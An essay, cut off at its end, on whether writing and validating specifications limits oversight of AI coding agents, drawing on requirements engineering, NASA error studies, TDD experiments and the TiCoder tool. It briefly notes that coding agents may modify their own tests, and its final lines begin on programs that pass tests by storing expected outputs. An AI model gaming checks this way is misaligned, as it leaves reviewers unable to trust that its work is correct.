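# When AI Writes the Code, Does Specification Become the Oversight Bottleneck?

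## Specification, verification and review, and how one of them becomes a bottleneck

A software specification is a statement of what a program must do. It can be prose, tests or formulas in logic, and people can judge the program against it. Programmers have always worked from specifications of some kind, often no more than a sentence in an email, and filled in the rest while writing the code. Coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps to finish a task, now produce a growing share of that code. According to *When AI builds itself*, by the AI company Anthropic, the company's model Claude had written more than 80% of its newly merged code as of May 2026. The share was in the low single digits before Anthropic released a research preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025.

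People at such companies spend less time typing code and more time describing what they want and checking the result. If those tasks take as long as before, they may limit how much work anyone can safely hand over.

### From a wish to a running program

Software starts from a requirement, which is something the user or the world needs to be true once the software is in use, whether or not anyone has written it down. Somebody turns the requirement into a specification, and a programmer or an agent writes a program from it. Verification is checking that the program meets its specification, while validation is checking that the specification says what people want. Review is looser: a person looks at the result and decides whether to accept it. On most teams, people review pull requests, which are proposed changes to a codebase that need approval before anyone merges them. A good reviewer does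 some verification and some validation, and may notice that the code departs from the instructions or that the instructions were a bad idea.

All this checking depends on an oracle, meaning whatever determines whether an output is correct. An oracle can be a test, a reference program, a proof checker or a person. Teams that use coding agents put many automatic oracles into the harness, the tests, tools, rules and feedback that they build around the agent.

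A very small request is enough to show where things go wrong. Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, an article from Microsoft Research, takes the instruction to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], it has two reasonable meanings:

- keep one copy of each number, which gives [1, 2, 3, 4];
- drop every number that occurs more than once, which gives [1, 3, 4].

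Suppose two people ask a language model to remove the duplicates from a list. One is cleaning up a mailing list and wants to keep one copy of each address, while the other is looking for customers who bought only once and wants every repeated name removed entirely. The model typically writes a one-line function that keeps one copy, which runs without error for both people but gives the second the wrong result. The instruction is an underspecified request, one that leaves open a choice that matters to the person making it. The difference between what that person wants and what the program does is the intent gap. Running more tests will not expose the gap unless somebody first decides which output the tests should expect.

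### A correct program that does the wrong thing

Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson gave the classic account of how these pieces fit together. Their framework reached its mature form, as Zave recounts, in a 1997 paper called "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". It separates three kinds of statement, which the University of Waterloo's *Terminology* summarises for students. The requirements R describe the environment as the customer would like it to be because of the machine. Domain knowledge K describes what is true of the environment whatever the machine does. The specification S describes behaviour that a programmer can implement directly. *The Meaning of Requirements and Adaptation* (2012) writes the condition for success as

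K, S ⊢ R

which means that R follows logically from K and S taken together. The program, for its part, must satisfy S.

K is there because a machine usually has no access to the things people care about. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) works through the software for a coin-operated turnstile at a zoo. The customer requires that entries never exceed payments. The software cannot detect a person entering the zoo or make anyone insert a coin. It can only register coins and pushes on the barrier, and lock or unlock the mechanism. Two facts about turnstiles connect these abilities to the requirement: nobody can enter without first pushing the barrier, and nobody can push a locked barrier. Given these facts, the software can meet the requirement by following a rule that mentions only coins, pushes and locks, which is roughly to keep the barrier locked unless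 somebody has paid for the next push.

This arrangement can fail in two ways. The program may violate its specification, S, which is an ordinary bug. Or it may satisfy S while R is still not met, because S leaves something out or K is false.

Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, illustrates the failure of K with an aircraft example that he credits to Jackson. The requirement is that pilots can engage reverse thrust only while the aircraft is moving on the runway. The control software cannot sense "moving on the runway", so the specification enables reverse thrust if and only if sensors on the wheels are sending pulses. The domain knowledge, K, is that the sensors pulse exactly when the wheels turn, and the wheels turn exactly when the aircraft is moving on the runway. Together, the specification and K imply the requirement. In September 1993 a Lufthansa flight touched down very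 lightly on a wet runway in Warsaw. The flight computer failed to detect the landing and reverse thrust would not engage, although on Easterbrook's simplified account the software met its specification throughout. The aircraft overran the runway and caught fire, and two people died. Easterbrook counts the failure to detect the landing as a major factor among several in the accident.

Tests and proofs, as programmers normally use them, check only whether a program meets its specification, S. A test checks this for particular inputs. Formal verification, a machine-checked mathematical proof that a program meets a specification written in logic, covers every possible input. Neither would have helped in Warsaw. An engineer could also write K and R in logic and have a machine check that R follows from K and S. Easterbrook counts this step as verification because a machine can do it, though it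 fits equally well under validation, since it concerns whether S is the right specification. The reverse-thrust argument would have passed this check too, because its derivation is valid, and only someone who knows about wet runways could tell that one of its premises is false.

### What happens when only the coding gets faster

Suppose a feature takes 10 hours to specify, 20 to code and 10 to review. Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, gives the effect of speeding up one part of such a process:

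overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − P) + P/s)

Here P is the share of the original time that the part takes, and s is the factor by which it gets faster. Coding takes 20 of the 40 hours, so P is 0.5. If agents make coding ten times faster, the overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.05), or about 1.8, and the 40 hours become 22. People still do the specifying and reviewing, which take 20 of those 22 hours, or 91%. Making the coding instantaneous would save only another 2 hours, while halving the review time would save 5. A person who works 40 hours a week can specify and review two such features in that time, however many agents are available to write code.

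The example simplifies by holding human hours constant. Better tools may shorten review, but review may also take longer. InfoQ (2026) reported that review time rose 91% on teams with high AI adoption.

Real data show the same kind of drop-off between writing code and releasing it. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub and compared those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who had adopted every generation of tool, up to agents that work unattended, made 180% more commits (recorded changes to the code). The number of projects they worked on rose 50%, and the number of releases rose 30%. The researchers attribute the difference to human bottlenecks later in the process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort,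 which is low enough that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. In their model, even unlimited automatic coding yields only a finite gain.

That is decent evidence that something other than coding limits output, but it does little to show which human task is responsible. A release can also contain any number of changes, so a team that ships more in each release would look much like one whose output has stalled. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic describes human code review as its own constraint and calls the situation a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

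### Waiting for approval, or shipping without knowing

Amdahl's law describes a delivery bottleneck, in which finished code waits because the people who must approve it are busy. This is easy to notice because the queue grows and people complain. *The Final Bottleneck*, a February 2026 essay by a programmer, describes one remedy: the software project Pi automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers have no reason to trust.

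An oversight bottleneck is the human task whose capacity limits how much work people can delegate and still tell whether it is right. When a team exceeds that capacity, work may ship on time without anyone knowing whether it is correct. Removing a delivery bottleneck can weaken oversight. If the team in the example skips review altogether, its feature takes 12 hours instead of 22 and the delivery bottleneck is gone, but the team also loses the 10 hours in which somebody might have noticed a mistake. Statistics on commits and releases would show the faster delivery but not the lost review.

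Skipping line-by-line review does not always mean giving up oversight. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) describes how engineers came to trust compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. As checking every generated instruction became impractical, they turned to correctness proofs, standard test suites and automated comparisons between compilers. Hardly anyone now regards unread machine code as a lapse of oversight. The paper also notes that the comparison is limited, because coding agents infer what an underspecified request means and may modify their own tests. A compiler works from a language with defined rules, while an agent often works from a request like "remove duplicates". A team that stops reading code therefore needs another way to tell whether the code is correct, and some reason to trust that method.

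### Four candidates for the scarce step

A project's bottleneck could be writing the specification, validating it, implementing it, or reviewing the result, and each would leave different evidence.

If writing the specification is the bottleneck, people know what they want and would recognise a correct specification, but producing one takes most of the effort, and the rest goes smoothly once it exists. Imperial College London's *The Specification Spectrum* argues that a complete formal specification for a messy real-world application is often longer and harder to write than the application itself. Few projects need anything so complete. An essay from the technical publisher O'Reilly suggests that a small, well-bounded task usually needs only a goal, a few examples, some acceptance criteria and a note of what is out of scope.

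When validation is scarce, the result is programs that pass every check but still disappoint the people who asked for them. *SpecGuardBench* (2026) offers evidence of a related weakness in agents. In this benchmark, an agent receives a prose specification, the surrounding code and a working reference implementation, and must write executable checks and scenarios to run them on. The main problem was that the checks did not faithfully capture the specification; scenarios that failed to exercise the code were a smaller problem. The benchmark measures only part of the difficulty because it takes the prose as given, and a real user's prose may be wrong.

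When review is the bottleneck, the specification is good but checking the result against it takes too much human time, so work queues up or visible defects slip through. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) describes how users check agents' output by hand, which is tedious, and how unit tests (small automated tests of individual pieces of code) often don't suit the task or the user's expertise. It proposes giving users evidence that suits the work, such as a rendered page for a web design or a written summary of how a data pipeline treats missing values.

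An agent that fails despite having a validated specification and a reliable oracle is a sign that implementation is the bottleneck. On vaguer tasks, the cause of failure is harder to identify. Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on its most open-ended coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another instance of Claude. These tasks by definition lack a clear specification, so the remaining failures could come from weak coding or an unclear goal. Comparing the program with the specification as written helps distinguish the two. If the program conforms and the user is still unhappy, better coding will not help.

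### Lahiri's case for validation

Lahiri's article, published in March 2026, argues that the bottleneck is validating specifications. Agents produce code faster than people can examine it, and the code tends to look right whether or not it is. Tools for checking programs against formal specifications have matured over decades, but they need a specification to check against. Language models can now draft one, but someone must still confirm that the draft captures what the user meant, and Lahiri argues that only the user can judge that. Automated measures of whether a specification accepts correct outputs and rejects wrong ones can help, but they also need examples of what counts as correct.

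He proposes a range of specifications rather than full formal ones for everyone. The range begins with tests, such as one stating that [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] should become [1, 3, 4]. Next come code contracts, which are conditions the computer checks while the program runs. Logical contracts, written in languages such as Dafny and Verus, go further by allowing a proof that the code meets them for all inputs. At the far end are special-purpose languages in which the specification is complete enough for a tool to generate correct code from it. Teams can focus their effort where ambiguity is likely and move further along the range where the stakes justify it.

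His own example shows how easily a specification can leave out a requirement. To specify the second meaning of "remove duplicates", he gives a contract with two conditions: every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input, and every number that occurs exactly once in the input appears in the result. The contract rules out [1, 2, 3, 4], as intended, but it accepts [4, 3, 1] and even [1, 1, 3, 4], because neither condition mentions order or repetition in the output. The user may not care about order, but she presumably doesn't want duplicates in the result.

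Specification errors matter more when code is disposable. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) recommends that reviewers audit the specification instead of each line of generated code, and warns that an error in the specification spreads to every implementation generated from it.

Lahiri's argument depends heavily on models being able to write useful specifications with little effort. If they can't, writing specifications remains the limiting step, and he calls the lack of formal specifications a key bottleneck today. He acknowledges that the supporting experiments mostly use self-contained benchmark functions. It is much less clear what a full specification of a large, changing application would look like.

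Easterbrook raised another difficulty long before coding agents existed. People often discover what they want by using a prototype, so the problem cannot be fully stated before someone has tried a solution. Reviewing a running program is then a way to validate the specification, and it becomes more practical when code takes little effort to produce. An agent can build both versions of "remove duplicates" and let the user pick. I think this weakens Lahiri's argument when software has faults that are visible in ordinary use, as a web page does. It weakens the argument much less for reverse thrust, where a prototype could behave perfectly in every demonstration and still fail when an aircraft landed lightly on a wet runway.

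## Requirements errors in software written by people

Complaints about requirements are much older than coding agents. Some early programmers regarded requirements as correct by definition. If a customer asked for a program to "do payroll", that was the requirement, and the programmer was not supposed to question it. According to *Software requirements are they really a problem*, an early paper on the subject, fewer people held this view as the industry gained experience with it.

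### Voyager and Galileo

Some of the most detailed evidence comes from spacecraft, whose engineers keep careful records of errors. *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical embedded systems* (Lutz, 1993) covers 387 errors that engineers found during integration and system testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. For each error, the engineers had filled in a form describing the problem, their analysis and the fix. Lutz classed an error as safety-related if its potential effects were significant or catastrophic, and counted 87 such errors on Voyager and 122 on Galileo, a little over half the total. The engineers caught them before the software went into use, but Lutz wanted to know why so many had remained until integration and system testing.

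She traced each error from the fault in the program to the human mistake that caused it, and then to the weakness in the development process that made the mistake likely. For example, a program might send the wrong signal to a device because a programmer misunderstood the device's interface, and the programmer might have misunderstood it because the systems engineers and the software team rarely talked.

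She sorted the faults in the programs into four types:

- Behavioural faults, where the software performs a function but does it wrongly, made up 52% of the safety-related errors on Voyager and 47% on Galileo.
- Operating faults are missing operations, often a check that incoming data are reasonable.
- Conditional faults are nearly always a wrong value in a condition or limit. Of these, 73% were safety-related.
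- Interface faults are incorrect interactions with other parts of the system.

Lutz found that the main human error behind the behavioural, operating and conditional faults, most of which sound like programming mistakes, was a failure to recognise or understand the requirements. Nearly half of the safety-related errors of this kind involved a requirement that nobody had identified. Interface faults came overwhelmingly from poor communication between the development team and other groups, and rarely from poor communication within the team. Programmers often lacked documentation of how the hardware behaved, so they worked from false or incomplete domain knowledge, the K in Zave and Jackson's condition.

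Errors that were not safety-related more often came from the design phase. The study therefore supports the claim that safety-related errors on these two spacecraft tended to start with the requirements, but not the broader claim that most bugs do.

Even that needs some caution, because the sample favours requirements errors. It begins at integration testing, after programmers had presumably removed many ordinary coding slips through their own tests and reviews, which miss errors in the specification. Hindsight also affects the classification. If a program accepts an absurd sensor reading, one analyst may blame a careless programmer and another a missing requirement to check the reading. Lutz recommended explicitly including such checks in the requirements, which makes whoever writes the requirements responsible for them.

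Later evidence from NASA is mixed. In an analysis of software change requests, NASA (2016) reported that coding, interface and integration faults together were about as common as requirements and design faults, or more common. An article published by NASA (2013) describes a review of 130 root causes, most of which came from inadequate understanding of the requirements and design of a function or interface, not from coding errors. The findings may differ partly because interface faults can be classified in more than one way. If a programmer sends a value in the wrong unit because nobody wrote down which unit the hardware requires, the fault is in the code but its cause is missing knowledge, so an analyst could reasonably count it as a coding fault or a requirements fault.

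Poorly written specifications were part of the problem on Voyager and Galileo. Imprecise or unsystematic specifications were more than twice as likely to accompany safety-related functional faults as other functional faults, and Lutz recommended adding formal specifications to the prose. A formal notation forces people to be precise about the requirements they have thought of, but it helps much less with the ones they have missed. For those, she recommended looking for hazards early and encouraging informal communication between teams.

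### What companies complain about

*Naming the Pain in Requirements Engineering* (Méndez Fernández, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) reports a survey that reached beyond spacecraft to companies in fields ranging from finance and insurance to cars and public administration. The survey, known as NaPiRE, ran in ten countries in 2014 and 2015. Of the 354 organisations that agreed to take part, 228 finished the questionnaire, 74 of them in Brazil. Usually one person answered for each company, choosing the five most critical problems from a list of 21 and saying which had caused projects to fail.

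| Problem | Companies naming it among their five worst | Of those, share blaming it for project failure |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete or hidden requirements | 109 (48%) | 39% |
| Poor communication between team and customer | 93 (41%) | 48% |
| Changing goals, processes or requirements | 76 (33%) | 51% |
| Requirements too abstract | 76 (33%) | 37% |
| Not enough time | 72 (32%) | 33% |

Incomplete or hidden requirements ranked among the top three problems for small, medium and large companies, and both for companies that planned everything in advance and for those that worked in short cycles with frequent changes. The first three problems in the table mostly concern finding out what customers want, or keeping up as it changes. Overly abstract requirements are closer to a writing problem, and as many companies chose them as chose changing goals. But a requirement may be abstract because nobody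 has found out the details, so the two kinds of problem can overlap.

The survey is weaker evidence of how much requirements matter compared with other sources of trouble, because all 21 problems on its list concerned requirements work or its surroundings. A company whose main problem was bad code could not report it.

Its evidence about causes is weaker still. Respondents described causes in their own words, and researchers sorted the answers into categories. The most common were lack of time and lack of experience among the people handling requirements, each cited by 18% of companies, followed by weak qualifications at 14%. Only 9% said the customer did not know what he wanted. These are opinions about past projects, often about colleagues' failings, and the researchers could not check them because the survey was anonymous. Some answers are circular, because poor communication with the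 customer appears both as a problem and as a cause of problems. One respondent complained that customers "have no time to explain what they actually need". If that is common, projects are short of the customer's attention, and faster programming would not fix that.

### Brooks on deciding what to build

The general argument that requirements are the hard part is usually credited to Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system. In his 1986 essay "No Silver Bullet", Brooks divided the difficulties of software into essential and accidental ones. The essential work is deciding what data the program handles, how its parts relate and what should happen in each case. The accidental work is expressing those decisions in a programming language and checking that the code matches them. Brooks thought that earlier advances, such as high-level programming languages,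 had mostly removed accidental work. He argued that eliminating the rest could not make programmers ten times as productive unless it still took more than nine-tenths of all effort.

Brooks considered deciding precisely what to build the hardest part of the essential work. He wrote that no other part did as much damage when done wrong or was as hard to fix later.

Brooks argued from experience and offered no measurements. His claim is also about how hard the work is, which doesn't determine how much time it takes. A very hard decision can still take only an afternoon, and getting it wrong may ruin the project without delaying it. Coding agents also now do some of the work that Brooks counted as essential in 1986, such as choosing a data structure or deciding what happens when a payment fails. His argument therefore sets no fixed limit on what agents can take over. It applies best to choices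 that depend on what a particular customer wants, which an agent cannot settle by being a better programmer.

Brooks thought customers could not specify a modern software product completely and correctly until they had tried some versions of it. He therefore recommended building prototypes and growing the software gradually, rather than having customers write better specifications before coding starts.

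### Building something to find out what it should do

William Swartout and Robert Balzer had made a related argument in a short 1982 paper, "On the Inevitable Intertwining of Specification and Implementation". They disagreed with the accepted advice of the time, which was to finish the specification before starting to implement it, and argued that implementation changes the specification in two ways.

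Implementing a specification exposes limits that it omitted. For example, a programmer who stores a growing list in a fixed block of memory has to set a maximum length. Implementation also suggests improvements. A programmer adding a search command to a text editor may reuse an existing pattern-matching routine, notice that it can do more than find exact words, and add those abilities to the specification.

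Their main example is a machine that sorts packages. Packages slide down a branching set of pipes, and switches at the branches direct each one to its bin. The obvious specification is that every package reaches the correct bin. But packages slide at unpredictable speeds, and a switch cannot safely move while a package is inside it. If two packages for different bins travel too close together, the switch cannot change in time and one of them goes to the wrong place. The designers then have to decide what the machine should do about a misrouted package. It might, for example, report where the package ended up. They had little reason to consider this until they had worked out how the machine would sort packages.

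If Swartout and Balzer are right, a complete specification written in advance may be impossible for many systems, however skilled the writer. If people learn their requirements partly by building, as Easterbrook also held, faster coding gives them more chances to learn, whereas it would only leave more programmers or agents waiting if requirements had to be complete before coding began. A customer who once saw a single prototype after two months could see several in a week and reject most of them. Some of the apparent shortage of specification would then have been due to how slow and expensive it was to experiment.

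The spacecraft errors partly support this. Engineers found many of the missing requirements when they assembled the software and ran it with the rest of the system. *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems* (Lutz and Mikulski, 2004) reported that on complicated systems such as spacecraft, people continue to discover requirements during deployment and afterward.

But the engineers also needed something realistic to run the software on. An agent can rewrite a flight program overnight, but that doesn't help anyone understand how a valve behaves in space. A simulator helps only as far as its builders understood the valve. Someone also has to look at each version and notice what is wrong with it, which is again a problem if the customer has no time.

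Swartout and Balzer still thought that programmers should write specifications, keep unnecessary implementation decisions out of them, and maintain software by changing the specification and then deriving the program from it again. This was laborious in 1982. Agents make deriving the program much easier, provided that somebody updates the specification with what they learned from each prototype.

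### Does a late fix cost 100 times more?

According to a familiar rule of thumb, a requirements error costs up to 100 times more to fix after delivery than at the start of a project. If that were generally true, it would be expensive for a team to wait until the program was running to find its mistakes.

The figure comes from Barry Boehm, who collected data from large projects of the 1970s at companies such as TRW and IBM. In 2001 he and Victor Basili wrote that the ratio was closer to 5 to 1 for small, non-critical systems, but popular versions tend to omit this qualification. QRA Corp's *How to eliminate over half of all design errors before they occur*, a page promoting requirements analysis, cites "numerous studies" for an exponential rise in cost and adds that more than half of all engineering errors originate in the requirements.

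Such ratios can be misleading even when the underlying records are accurate. Suppose a requirements review takes 20 hours and finds 40 errors, while the final system test takes 100 hours and finds 2. The time spent per error found rises from half an hour to 50 hours, a factor of 100, even if no error became harder to fix. The errors that survive until the end are also likely to be subtle, and might have taken just as long to resolve earlier.

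Tim Menzies and colleagues tested the claim on newer data in "Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?", published in 2016. Across 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, they found that problems did not consistently take more effort to resolve when developers dealt with them later. Those projects followed an unusually disciplined development method, which may have kept late fixes easy, and the study measured developers' effort, not the harm an error does to users. The finding is still good evidence against treating the hundredfold increase as a general law.

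Some late errors are ruinous, especially when hardware has been designed around a mistaken requirement or when the error injures somebody. On spacecraft, however, software is usually the only thing engineers can still fix during assembly, testing and launch operations, according to NASA's 2013 article. They sometimes change the software to make up for a hardware problem because changing the hardware is no longer practical, so a late software fix may be the cheapest option.

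Coding agents should lower the cost of rewriting code. They do less to lower other costs, such as those of repeating a safety certification or correcting years of wrongly recorded data. Using prototypes to find requirements errors therefore makes most sense when people can discover the errors before anyone depends on the program.

### What specialists still could not do in 2025

In September 2025, 27 researchers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a conference centre in Germany, to discuss how people should write and maintain specifications. *Specification Engineering*, their report by Chechik, Kang and colleagues, first describes a disagreement over what counts as a specification. Some participants reserved the word for a description of what a program should do, while others applied it to almost any software document, including the code. They eventually gave up on a definition and agreed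 to discuss properties instead, such as whether a specification is formal, readable or easy to change.

They also had no shared account of what makes a specification good. A working group on quality judged that teaching neglects validation and that many engineers undervalue studying the domain. Existing techniques, including Zave and Jackson's work on the turnstile, had not made validation accessible across fields. Validation can also take a lot of work. In Zave's formal model of network architecture, 62% of the code exists only for validation.

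Participants also discussed how to combine specifications of small components into one for a whole system, particularly when the components do not perfectly meet their own specifications. Michael Whalen of Amazon Web Services, which makes heavy use of automated reasoning, said the grand challenge was proving properties that matter to customers across many separate services. People struggle to understand even short formulas. In an experiment with 181 participants, Shahar Maoz and Ilia Shevrin found that removing negation signs and reducing the number of operators were among the changes that most improved comprehension. Customers need to understand a formula to confirm that it describes what they want.

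The participants thought language models were useful for drafting specifications and for offering several readings of an ambiguous requirement, but they wanted people to choose among the results. One group called it a bad idea for non-experts to describe a domain with a model's help, because they cannot judge what the model produces. Another worried that a model that writes both the specification and the code may make the same mistake in each.

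Chechik and colleagues also list as an open question whether traditional specifications are still needed when users simply prompt an agent and give feedback until they accept the result. In this method, the history of prompts and feedback serves as the specification. It resembles the learning by building that Swartout and Balzer described, but it doesn't end with the updated specification they wanted. One of the working groups warned that the huge pull requests this method produces lead to a loss of knowledge about the software.

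## Approving tests instead of reading code

A test specifies the right output for a single input, so people who would struggle with a formula in logic can often judge whether a test is correct. A test also stays with the software, unlike feedback given in a long chat with an agent, so the team can rerun it after every change. If people could approve a few tests and trust whatever code passed them, they would have far less to read.

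### Writing the test first

In test-driven development (TDD), a programmer writes an automated test for something the program cannot do yet and watches the test fail. She then writes enough code to make it pass, tidies the code without changing its behaviour, and moves on to the next test.

In *Canon TDD*, a short definition of the method he popularised, the programmer Kent Beck starts with an earlier step, listing the situations the new behaviour has to cover. Someone writing a function that finds the shared elements of two lists might list ordinary lists, lists with nothing in common, and lists with repeated numbers. To write the test for repeated numbers, she has to decide whether a 2 that occurs twice in both lists should appear twice in the result. If she had gone straight to the code, she might have made that choice without noticing.

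Beck also warns against running the program and pasting its output into the test as the expected answer. A test written that way passes even if the program is wrong, because nobody has worked out the answer separately.

### Does the order matter?

Nachi Nagappan and colleagues studied three teams at Microsoft and one at IBM that had adopted TDD. Before release, their products had 40% to 90% fewer defects for their size than similar projects, and the teams estimated that initial development took 15% to 35% longer. Chang's *Exploding Software-Engineering Myths* reports that the researchers picked Microsoft projects under the same senior manager to keep the comparison fair. But the researchers didn't assign teams to a method at random, and teams that adopt TDD may also be more careful in other ways.

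Pooled results are more modest. In *The Effects of Test-Driven Development on External Quality and Productivity*, Rafique and Misic combined 27 studies and found a small improvement in quality and little or no effect on productivity. The industrial studies showed a much larger gain in quality and a much larger loss of productivity.

*A Family of Experiments on Test-Driven Development* (Santos, Vegas and colleagues, 2020), the largest set of controlled experiments, found no benefit from test-driven development (TDD). It covered 12 experiments with 411 participants at four companies and eight universities. Participants wrote small programs, sometimes with TDD and sometimes writing the tests after the code, in short cycles either way. Each program's score was the percentage of the researchers' own tests that it passed. Programs written with TDD scored about 7 points lower on average, with a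 95% confidence interval from 14.5 points lower to 0.3 points higher, so the difference was not statistically significant. Results varied widely between sites. At one company the average fell from 68 to 43 with TDD, and at another it rose from 50 to 68, though no more than eight people used each method there.

Every participant was new to TDD, which may have held them back. Santos and colleagues suggest another reason why TDD looked so much better in earlier case studies: most of them compared it with projects that left testing until after a long period of coding. The apparent benefit of TDD could then come from its short cycles, regardless of whether the test is written first. *A Dissection of the Test-Driven Development Process* (Fucci, Erdogmus and colleagues, 2016) had already found signs of this in 82 task records from 39 professionals on week-long courses. Short, steady cycles were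 associated with better and faster work, while writing the test before the code had no important influence. Differences in measurement may account for some of the remaining disagreement. *Relevant information in TDD experiment reporting* (2024) points out that experiments usually measure quality by running a set of acceptance tests, so the result depends partly on which tests the researchers chose.

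For people who delegate coding, the main weakness of these experiments is that the researchers supplied the requirements. Fucci and colleagues gave participants a fixed list of features. Their study measured how well people implement a specification, so it doesn't show whether writing tests helps someone notice that she hasn't decided how to handle repeated numbers.

### How TiCoder finds a question worth asking

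Writing good tests in advance is hard, partly because people have to think of the edge cases themselves. TiCoder, a research tool from Microsoft Research and university collaborators, has a language model write the tests and asks the user only to judge them. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022) introduced the idea. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes the full method and reports a user study.

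Lahiri, who worked on TiCoder, illustrates it with a request to find the shared elements of two lists. The model drafts several programs and several tests, and TiCoder runs every test on every program. Suppose there are six drafts, which behave as follows on two inputs:

| Drafts | Result for [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] | Result for [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] |
|---|---|---|
| Three that keep repeated numbers | [2, 3] | [2, 2] |
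| Two that list each shared number once | [2, 3] | [2] |
| One that wrongly returns every number in either list | [1, 2, 3, 4] | [1, 2, 3] |

The model has proposed [2, 3] as the right answer for the first input and [2, 2] for the second. TiCoder must decide which to show the user, and it prefers the test that divides the drafts most evenly. For each test it counts the drafts that pass and the drafts that fail, and computes

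score = smaller count / larger count

Five drafts pass the first test and one fails, so it scores 1/5. The second test scores 1 because three drafts pass and three fail, so the user sees it before the other. A test that every draft passes scores 0, because the user's answer would probably eliminate no drafts.

The user wants each number only once, so she answers that [2, 2] is wrong. TiCoder discards the three drafts that returned it. It then shows her the first test, and when she approves it, TiCoder also discards the draft that returned every number. The two remaining drafts agree on both inputs. In a second version of TiCoder, the user can supply the right output when the proposed one is wrong. If she had typed [2], that one answer would have eliminated all four unwanted drafts. She can also reply that a test has no right answer, as with the square root of a negative number, and TiCoder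 then discards nothing.

This saves attention because the user judges two small examples instead of comparing six programs. She also doesn't have to think of repeated numbers herself, because the disagreement between the drafts reveals that case. If every test split the drafts evenly, seven answers would reduce 100 drafts to one. The test stays with the program and will fail if a later change breaks the behavior she approved.

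The model's tests could not have identified the correct program without the user's review. In one example from Fakhoury and colleagues, the model wrote three programs and three tests, and two of the tests were wrong. One faulty program passed all three tests, while the correct program passed only one. A tool that picked the program with the most passes would have picked the faulty one.

### Fifteen people and three small functions

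Fakhoury and colleagues tested TiCoder with 15 people, six from industry and nine from academia. For each of three short Python tasks, such as finding the smallest number missing from a sorted list, participants were given five programs, four of them faulty, and had to say which was correct, if any. The programs were written by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 or taken from the benchmark. Each participant did one task with only the list of programs. Before choosing a program in the other two tasks, they judged two tests as right or wrong in one and supplied the outputs for two tests in the other.

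| | Correct judgments | Average time | Reported mental load (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Judging proposed outputs | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supplying outputs | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The rise from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, and the rise to 64% was not. Both versions of TiCoder significantly reduced the mental load that people reported. The differences in time could be due to chance.

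People made more mistakes when they had to supply an answer than when they judged a proposed one. One test asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0. Everyone who saw the proposed answer, 0, correctly approved it. Of those who had to supply the answer themselves, half wrote 3. Such a mistake eliminates every correct program. The researchers caution that people might not have caught the error if the model had proposed 3.

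The study is an early result on very small problems, and its set-up favoured TiCoder. The researchers chose tests that would eliminate one or two of the faulty programs, so participants who answered correctly had fewer programs left to examine. They still had to examine those, so the study does not show that people can approve tests and skip the code. The researchers also told participants what each function should do and answered their questions about it, so participants were checking programs against somebody else's intention. A user with only a half-formed idea of what she wants may find TiCoder's questions harder to answer, or may benefit more from them.

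Fakhoury and colleagues also ran TiCoder on two sets of benchmark problems, using a reference program to simulate a user who never makes mistakes. On one set, GPT-4-turbo's first program was correct 70% of the time. TiCoder's top choice was correct 81% of the time after one right-or-wrong answer from the simulated user, and 83% after five. Eliminating wrong drafts could not raise this above 87%, the share of problems for which at least one of the model's 100 drafts was correct. The gains would be smaller with real users, who sometimes answer wrongly.

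Later work has identified gaps more than it has repeated the result on larger software. Lahiri's 2026 article still relies on the 15-person study for evidence of the effect on people. Lahiri notes that drafting many versions becomes expensive when the task is a large feature instead of one function. Most requests also concern existing software, where the user wants one thing to change and everything else to stay the same. *Understanding Specification-Driven Code Generation with LLMs* (Rosa, Moreno-Lumbreras and colleagues, 2026) describes the design of a study on how human corrections to the specification and tests affect the program. Developers in the study revise the specification, then the tests and then the code. The paper was published before any results.

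Better models may also make TiCoder less useful in one respect, because it depends on the drafts behaving differently. In the earlier example of removing duplicates from a list, a better model might write only drafts that keep one copy of each item. The customer who wanted repeated items removed entirely might then never see a test that revealed the problem.

### When the model writes both the code and the tests

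Many agents write their own tests, and nobody approves them. This is convenient, but a model may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests, a risk raised at Dagstuhl.

Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, compared tests written before any code with tests written after faulty code. They had five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, write programs for three sets of benchmark problems, and kept the programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs. They then had models write tests for the same problems. Tests written after the faulty code detected the fault in about 14% of cases, compared with 25% for tests written first. Asking the model to reason step by step made no difference.

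So the order of writing, which mattered little in the experiments with people, seems to matter more for models. A model that has just written a program still has it in context when writing the tests, and tends to treat the program's behaviour as correct. This resembles Beck's mistake of pasting the program's output into the test. Even the independent tests missed three-quarters of the faults, but that figure would be too pessimistic for ordinary code, because the researchers deliberately chose faults that few of the benchmarks' own tests detected and used mostly small, cheap models.

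A team can reduce the problem by having the tests written before the code, or by having a different model or a person write them. It can also use existing tests, such as the suites people have built for compilers over the years. None of these helps if the request is ambiguous and everyone misreads it in the same way.

### Passing the test without doing the job

Tests check only particular inputs, so a program can in principle pass any set of them by storing those inputs and their expected outputs in a table, while doing nothing useful for any other input.

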